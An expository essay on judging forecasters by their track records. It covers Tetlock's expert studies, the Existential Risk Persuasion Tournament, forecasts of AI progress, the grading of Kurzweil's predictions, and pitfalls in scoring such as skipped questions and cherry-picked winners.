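Newspapers turned the study into a joke about experts being no better than dart-throwing chimps. The harshest version comes from a review quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*, which reports that experts were worse calibrated than if they had given each of the three outcomes a 33% chance. But equal probabilities are always calibrated, because exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time. Like an adviser who always states the base rate, a forecaster using them has no discrimination, because the forecasts are the same whichever outcome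 is coming.

The economist Bryan Caplan also objects, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find "dumb". This removed the subjects on which experts agree, where their advice is probably most reliable. Caplan's second objection, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, is that offering only sensible answer options improved the score of the chimpanzee, which stands for random guessing. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that no option allowed for GDP growth of a million per cent.

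The only laypeople in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than chance, so the results give no reason to prefer the public's judgement. The British politician Michael Gove nevertheless used them to dismiss expert warnings about Brexit. Tetlock calls this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

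Experts also varied widely around this average. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes did better and sometimes also beat the "more of the same" rule. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

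These points answer the joke, but they don't explain why the experts lost to simple extrapolation, which was scored on the same questions and options. For a client, that loss is the more damaging result, because anyone can assume "more of the same" for free. Tetlock himself thinks political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. If he is right, a forecasting score measures the weakest part of what they offer.

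### Bombs and borders

The main study contained almost no results on forecasts of ten years or more, because few had reached their deadlines by 2005. For the follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues returned to side exercises he had run with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups had judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back up the claim with a verified test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also judged 40 possible border changes, by secession, force or negotiation. Fifteen of the forecasters counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications.

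The researchers wanted moderately difficult questions, so they chose things that change slowly and left out countries, such as Iceland, that had no plausible route to a bomb or a border dispute. Each year's nuclear list had 21 entries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed.

The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with two baselines. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero. "Base rate" gives every event the frequency later observed for its time horizon, such as 12% for going nuclear within 25 years. Forecasters could not have known these frequencies in advance, so beating them takes some skill.

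| Question and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation experts clearly beat non-experts, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057, but border experts did not, with 0.097 against 0.092. Both groups were well calibrated on both subjects, so the proliferation experts' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts gave an average of 37% to the changes that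 happened and non-experts gave 41%, while both gave 14% to those that didn't.

When nuclear specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the danger because it makes their own work look important. One specialist explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces held them back. The specialist thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away, and that the Middle East was the unknown.

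That reasoning seems fairly simple. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of it: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether its leaders believe its survival is at stake, and whether an alliance could reassure them or sanctions could stop them. They suggest that experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than border changes because nuclear engineering rests on firmer principles than the study of secession does. This is plausible, but two subjects are too few to test it.

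### How accuracy fell over 25 years

Everyone's forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves beyond 25 years and projected that border forecasts would become no better than assigning 50% to every question just after 50 years, while proliferation experts would still beat that standard after a century. These projections are little more than a guess, because the curves were fitted to only three horizons.

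The experts' error on borders grew partly because more borders change over a longer period, which makes the questions harder for everyone, including a forecaster who knows the base rate. Between five and 25 years, the base-rate forecast's error rose from 0.09 to 0.17, nearly as much as the experts' error, which rose from 0.06 to 0.15. The experts' lead over the base-rate forecast was 0.03 at five years, 0.04 at ten and 0.02 at 25. On proliferation, their lead grew from nothing at five years to 0.06 at ten and 0.05 at 25. Five years was too short for the nuclear specialists to show what they knew, because only Pakistan went nuclear in that time.

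Tetlock and colleagues report that accuracy fell faster on the subject where experts had no early advantage, which suggests that short-range results might show where long-range expertise exists. That matters to anyone who hopes to test an adviser on short questions before trusting them on long ones. But the early advantage in proliferation was 0.02 against 0.03, and it depended on a single country.

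### How risk adds up

A long-range forecaster also has to work out how a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

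The researchers took each person's five-year forecast and calculated what it implied for later dates. A 20% risk over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over 25, whereas adding gives 40% and 100%. The actual forecasts differed from the compounded figures by 8 percentage points on average, and from the added figures by 10. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more still raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Proliferation experts came closest to the compounded figures.

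The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk for the study's borders as a group was not constant. Ten per cent of them changed within five years, which would compound to 41% over 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%. One likely reason is that the least stable borders change first, leaving the safer ones. An adviser should compound the risk for each border separately, and only if there is no reason to expect that risk to change.

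### Scoring histories that didn't happen

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the excuse that history nearly went the other way, by rescoring the forecasts as if it had.

If Iran had acquired the bomb between 2008 and 2022, the proliferation experts' advantage would have risen slightly, from an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. The effect size is the average gap between experts' and non-experts' scores, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's scores would have been much worse, but the experts would have kept most of their lead, with an effect size of 0.36. In the border forecasts, experts and non-experts would have scored about the same if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

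In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. Non-experts put it at 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts have the better Brier score on these questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If nuclear weapons had been used before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would then have widened the gap. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for this sort of question because it gives forecasters more reason to take small chances of catastrophe seriously.

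As they point out, the reversal is a matter of logic, since whoever gave the lower probability always scores worse if the event occurs. But the absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence for the experts' figure. Twenty-five years without one had an 89% chance on the experts' average figure and 82% on the non-experts', so the outcome favours the experts' figure by only about 1.09 to 1. A war would have favoured the non-experts' figure by about 1.6 to 1.

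### Sceptics and moderates

The study was small, and the researchers say it was never a priority. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered on an eleven-point scale in steps of 10% and were told to write zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it hides the differences that matter most for rare disasters. A forecaster who put a risk at 4% over five years had to write zero, even though a 4% risk in every five-year period compounds to 18% over 25 years.

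The small number of events is an even bigger limitation. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with non-experts across 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon, and found a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). But only ten of those combinations ended with a new nuclear power, and Pakistan accounts for five of them, so the result depends heavily on the two groups' forecasts for three countries.

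Tetlock and colleagues describe how two camps would read these results. "Radical Skeptics" think that small accidents soon make history unpredictable. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire in December 2010 and sparked the Arab Spring. An expert could have called Tunisia a powder keg that year, but could have said the same for decades before. Sceptics can fairly point out that the researchers chose predictable questions in a calm period, and that expertise still didn't improve forecasts about borders. They can dismiss the proliferation result as luck, or attribute it to knowing that Sweden and Brazil had given up on nuclear weapons.

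"Moderate Meliorists" expect some subjects to be predictable over long periods and others not. They reply that the experts still led when the researchers removed the easy countries. One version kept only the three countries that went nuclear, which is unfair to the sceptics, because anyone who gave higher probabilities would score better on those cases. The experts also stayed ahead in the more convincing versions, which added Iran, then Iraq, Syria and Libya.

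The moderates are right that long-range forecasting is not impossible, since success on one subject is enough to show that. But a minister can't use that success to decide which other experts to believe about 2050, and the border results show that credentials aren't enough to decide it either.

Tetlock and colleagues want the two sides to design studies together and bet on the results beforehand. Sceptics might predict that expertise has zero effect beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and moderates might predict an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both predictions are bell curves, a new study that found 0.4 again would be about 800 times more likely under the moderates' prediction than under the sceptics'. Neither side could easily explain that result away, though sampling error in a small study would make it much weaker evidence.

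The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, the largest question in the study. Proliferation experts gave 29% and 40%, and non-experts gave 30% and 42%. On the moderates' view, the experts' estimates deserve more weight because the experts had the better record, but the two groups' estimates are so close that the extra weight makes little difference.

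## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The nuclear specialists of 1997 had a better record than the non-specialists, but the two groups gave nearly the same odds of nuclear war, so it hardly mattered which group one believed. Track records matter more when forecasters disagree. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people with very different views on whether humanity would survive the century. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, who had proved accurate on questions up to about two years ahead.

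The institute wanted to see whether either group could persuade the other. It also wanted to know whether the best forecasters of the next few years held a particular view of the risk by 2100. If they did, short-run scores could help people decide whose long-run advice to trust.

### Four months of argument

The tournament had 172 questions, on subjects from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological risk, describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups, argued and revised their answers. Finally, they read other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because a correct forecast of extinction could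 never be rewarded, on some questions they also rewarded people for predicting what their peers would say.

In their final forecasts, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years), the medians were 20% and 9%. The gap between the groups was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

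Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. This would make the lack of persuasion less puzzling than if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. As support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The same people overestimated how high other participants would put the risk from AI.

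Some participants gave a more mundane explanation in comments on the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited so long for feedback that they no longer remembered their reasoning well. This participant's team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant often wanted to set up calls, because written comments seemed a poor way to settle such complicated questions. Slow written exchanges over four months may not be a good test of whether arguments can change people's minds.

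The 6% also doesn't represent the view of experts in general. Dropout was 51% among the experts, compared with 19% among the superforecasters. In addition, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th. Educated members of the public did much worse and scored at roughly the 3rd percentile of the participants.

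Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Tetlock's political experts had failed to beat similar rules twenty years earlier. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

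The trend line is least useful when a trend is speeding up, and both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
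| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these four results favours the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters' in that row. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this would be the combined strength of the evidence only if the results were independent. Better models raise all four scores together, so the combined evidence is closer to that of a single question.

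The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Part of the overall tie between the two groups therefore probably comes from errors that cancelled out.

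### Short-run accuracy and the risk by 2100

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These scores therefore don't justify dismissing either the 6% or the 1% on the grounds that people with that level of concern forecast badly.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure skill well, so a link may still exist. Suppose each question is a coin toss. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, while another is always ten points off, saying 40% or 60%. After 38 independent questions, the worse forecaster will have the better Brier score about 31% of the time, and after 100 questions about 14% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reports simulations in which even 100 questions were too few, because chance outweighed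 the differences in long-run accuracy.

The Good Judgment Project did find lasting differences in skill, among volunteers who varied widely in ability. Nearly everyone in the 2022 tournament was either a proven forecaster or a specialist, and this narrower range of ability makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

Noise of this kind shrinks any correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

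Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that would recur if one repeated the measurement. Suppose it is 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.7 for the risk estimates, which are also noisy. (In a survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers about a millionfold.) A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute could easily have missed a moderate link. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.32, which the institute would probably have noticed. Under these assumptions, the result is good evidence against a strong link but weak evidence against a moderate one.

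More questions would reduce the noise, but that wouldn't help if they rewarded the wrong habits. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-run questions and may be a bad one for long-run questions. The rule suited the 38 questions well, since forecasting "no change" beat most individuals. Extinction would be an enormous change, so a forecaster who scores well by expecting small changes may have learned nothing about it.

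Another problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. When two people give the same forecast, the outcome can't show which of them to believe, and asking more ordinary questions wouldn't solve this. The two may expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean, or about whether people will control the systems that achieve them.

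To find short-run questions on which the two sides do disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 22 people. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

The answers would have to be very informative to move a sceptic from 0.12% to the worried group's initial 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 208. If each answer were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the sceptic would need nearly eight independent answers, all favouring catastrophe.

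The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no, which both groups expect, would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 and so provide almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

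### Who saw AI progress coming

A track record on AI alone might be more relevant than one that mixes AI with hydrogen prices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can directly measure a forecaster's calibration on AGI. The paper acknowledges that applying these records to long-range questions is still an open problem.

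A survey of this sort already exists for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of its 421 respondents. Most were early in their careers, many were worried about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

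The people who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This second comparison, with a different sample and a different long-run question, also did not find a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. It has a similar weakness, because the range of long-run opinion was narrow, with 90% of the sample expecting these machines by 2040.

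Over the following year the differences between kinds of forecaster became clearer. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he examined:

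| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

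Almost all the forecasts were poor on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics that carry a $1 million reward. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI superforecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail.

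Todd attributes his errors to hedging. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Many careful forecasters would have hedged in the same way, and in most fields that would have been the right choice.

This record favours people who know AI well, but less than the long list of misses suggests. Most of the misses happened because AI improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look good over these 18 months, and company leaders have commercial reasons to predict it. Optimism about AI's abilities also didn't guarantee accuracy about its effects on society. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's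 most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

Superforecasters have also changed their views since. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39, to 7.89, while experts' rose by 0.20, to 8.06. Both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expected this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

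Even these revised forecasts soon seemed to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The survey asked the panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the best result when the survey opened.

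Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do, but they are more optimistic about AI. About 70% of them think AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Their poor record on the speed of AI progress was a good reason to discount their old timelines, but it is a much weaker reason to discount their estimates of the danger, because those also depend on how people and governments respond.

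### A treaty at 1%

Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ran into this problem when he dismissed AI systems' forecasts of a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow AI. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time they really challenged his worldview.

He has a reasonable case. AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, and the AI forecasters made the same mistake about the Millennium problems as the humans did. No government has signed a treaty like this one, so there is no obvious base rate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a survey report in which many forecasters thought AI did well on weather, sport and finance but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a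 commercial interest in that conclusion. Short-run accuracy also revealed little about long-run judgement in the 2022 tournament, so a bot's success on this season's elections may reveal little about a treaty that might be decades away.

The case against him is stronger. The anomaly he relies on concerns how fast AI improves, but the treaty depends mainly on what two rival governments will agree to, which is much closer to the questions on which forecasters have earned their reputation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The one relevant result above on the politics of AI goes against Alexander's side, since a group that shared many of its worries expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Faster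 progress might frighten governments into a treaty, but it could equally convince each of them that it must not slow down.

He also did not raise this objection to the same systems' forecasts about colds, although that question was also long-range and had no close precedent. He was pleased when a human superforecaster agreed with those forecasts. If the systems should be ignored on unfamiliar questions, both forecasts should be ignored.

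Setting the figures aside also leaves open what should replace them. One option is to correct them for the known bias. On the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, the experts' average implied odds about three times as high as the superforecasters' average did. Tripling the odds of the treaty raises 1% to 3% and 2.2% to 6%. This correction is generous, because it applies an error about test scores to diplomacy, and the treaty still remains unlikely.

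The question, as Alexander reports it, needs a deadline before anyone can settle the dispute. He and the systems could also forecast nearer steps, such as whether the two governments will hold formal talks on inspecting data centres by the end of 2027. A dozen such questions would be a noisy test of skill, but they would cover the subject where he thinks he knows better.

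## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and other records that are hard to grade

Many public predictions lack a deadline, as Alexander's treaty question does, or leave some other term undefined. People grade them anyway, and the result can depend more on the grader than on the forecaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a good example because he wrote down many predictions that others could check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes technology and daily life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

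Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, split the predictions into 172 statements and had nine outside volunteers mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site that rewards good deeds with points, marked them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

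| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Correct | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

"Correct" here includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". "In between" covers Kurzweil's "partially correct" and the volunteers' "cannot decide". The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the marks they gave.

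Lateness explains little of the gap. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, but his figure is still 78% without them. Armstrong also allowed two extra years, until the end of 2011, for the predictions to come true.

### Reading the predictions word by word

Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays and printers use short-distance wireless links. He marks this correct, and points out that he never said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose own office was full of cables, called it weakly true. One of Armstrong's readers called it false, because wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones. Kurzweil graded the word "disappearing", which describes a direction, so a small shift towards wireless is enough to satisfy it. The reader graded the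 claim about devices, which describes a state of affairs but doesn't specify whether all, most or some of them must be wireless.

Kurzweil also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, and he marks this correct too. His evidence includes computers in hearing aids, but also iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. To accept all of it, a grader has to count a music player as a personal computer and a pocket as a way of embedding one. The grader also has to take "commonly" to mean that examples are easy to find. A reader in 1999 would probably have expected the prediction to mean more than that.

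Kurzweil also changes what he counts as a portable computer. To show that people mainly use portable computers, he cites laptop sales, which overtook desktop sales in late 2008, 38.6 million to 38.5 million. To show that most portable computers have no keyboard, he counts music players, cameras and phones. The broad meaning would make both predictions true, and his book did mention devices that make phone calls and give directions. But a reader who took "portable computer" to mean a laptop, as Kurzweil does when he cites the sales figures, would have expected laptops without keyboards.

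Graders can disagree even when a prediction is clearly worded. Kurzweil predicted that people would create "the majority of text" by dictating to a computer. He concedes that they didn't, but marks the prediction partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular on phones. Armstrong marked it false. They disagree about how much credit a miss deserves, which Kurzweil hadn't settled in advance.

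### How many predictions are there?

Kurzweil's percentage also depends on how he divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. That is 94%, compared with 86% when he counted 147 predictions.

In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage scores 50% if it is counted as two predictions but is a miss if it is counted as one. Similarly, if three predictions depend on a fourth, a grader can count four hits when they all come true but only one miss when they all fail.

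The volunteers' 42% is also an imperfect measure of Kurzweil's accuracy. Armstrong recruited them from two internet forums, and some may not have known about products that existed in 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), he told them to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, which lowers the score, and not to penalise trivial ones, which raises it. For 2019, the statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

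Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself. Kurzweil's predictions were often specific enough that chance would rarely have produced them, so this seems fair, but nobody put the same questions to other forecasters in 1999. (Armstrong later returned to the predictions as one of five cases in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.)

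### How records flatter their owners

Vague wording lets forecasters choose what a prediction meant after they know the outcome. Kent's colleagues had this problem with "serious possibility", but it also arises with words for quantities such as "many", "routinely" and "widespread", which can mean anything from 5% to 95%.

When a prediction has no deadline, the forecaster can always say it hasn't come true yet. In 2018 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. Its authors marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Without the deadline, they could have claimed a hit. A loose date can also give forecasters credit for luck. Two of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most teaching would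 be remote, were false that year but seem to have come true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

An adviser can also make a claim in one place and its opposite in another. Suppose a commentator gives a ceasefire an 80% chance in a newspaper column and a 20% chance in a podcast. Whatever happens, one forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04, and the commentator can quote that one. Scoring both gives an average of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% both times.

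A milder version of this problem appears in Kurzweil's prediction that services would store people's files centrally, but that most people would prefer to keep private information under their own physical control. He marks this correct, although a survey he cites found that 69% of online Americans already used webmail, online storage or web-based software. If people had avoided these services, he could have cited the second half of the prediction as correct.

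### Answering only the easy questions

Suppose a website asks 100 questions, of which 20 are easy. Ann answers only the easy ones and gets an average Brier score of 0.05. Ben answers all 100, and averages 0.03 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones. Ben's overall score is (20 × 0.03 + 80 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.166, so Ann appears more than three times as accurate, although Ben did better on the questions they both answered.

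The website can deal in several ways with the 80 questions Ann skipped. The last row assumes that the average forecast of all users scores 0.19 on the hard questions.

| Treatment of skipped questions | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Compare only the 20 shared questions | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Enter 50% for Ann | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| Enter the average user's forecast for Ann | 0.162 | 0.166 |

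Comparing shared questions is fair, but it discards most of Ben's work and doesn't show how Ann would do on hard questions. Entering 50% for skipped questions removes the benefit of skipping, but it penalizes specialists heavily, especially when most of the events are unlikely. If each event has a 10% chance, a default of 50% adds an expected penalty of 0.25 per question, while anyone who knew the base rate could expect 0.09. Entering the average user's forecast penalizes specialists less, but it puts Ann back in the lead by crediting her with other people's work. No default suits every purpose, so the website should announce its rule before anyone starts forecasting.

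Item response theory is a statistical alternative that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. Open Philanthropy mentioned it as a possible remedy but had not evaluated it in detail. It needs forecasts from many people on overlapping sets of questions, which a lone adviser's record doesn't provide.

### Publishing only the winners

If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, each person has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right. On average one person will, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the public sees only that person's guesses, the record looks perfect, but the same person will get about five of the next ten flips right.

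This remains a problem even when someone has real skill. Suppose one of the 1,024 can call each flip with 90% accuracy. That person has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, while the other 1,023 will produce about one perfect record between them on average. A perfect record therefore has only about a 26% chance of belonging to the skilled guesser. A newsletter publisher can exploit this by starting many newsletters and advertising the one that did best, and a leaderboard with many AI entrants carries the same risk without anyone intending it.

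### Excuses and hindsight

Forecasters with bad records also reinterpret them. Tetlock catalogued the defences that the political experts he studied used when events proved them wrong. CXO Advisory's summary of *Expert Political Judgment* names three: the forecast was only off on timing, it nearly came true, or the expert had bad luck. Experts who relied on such defences changed their minds less after a wrong forecast.

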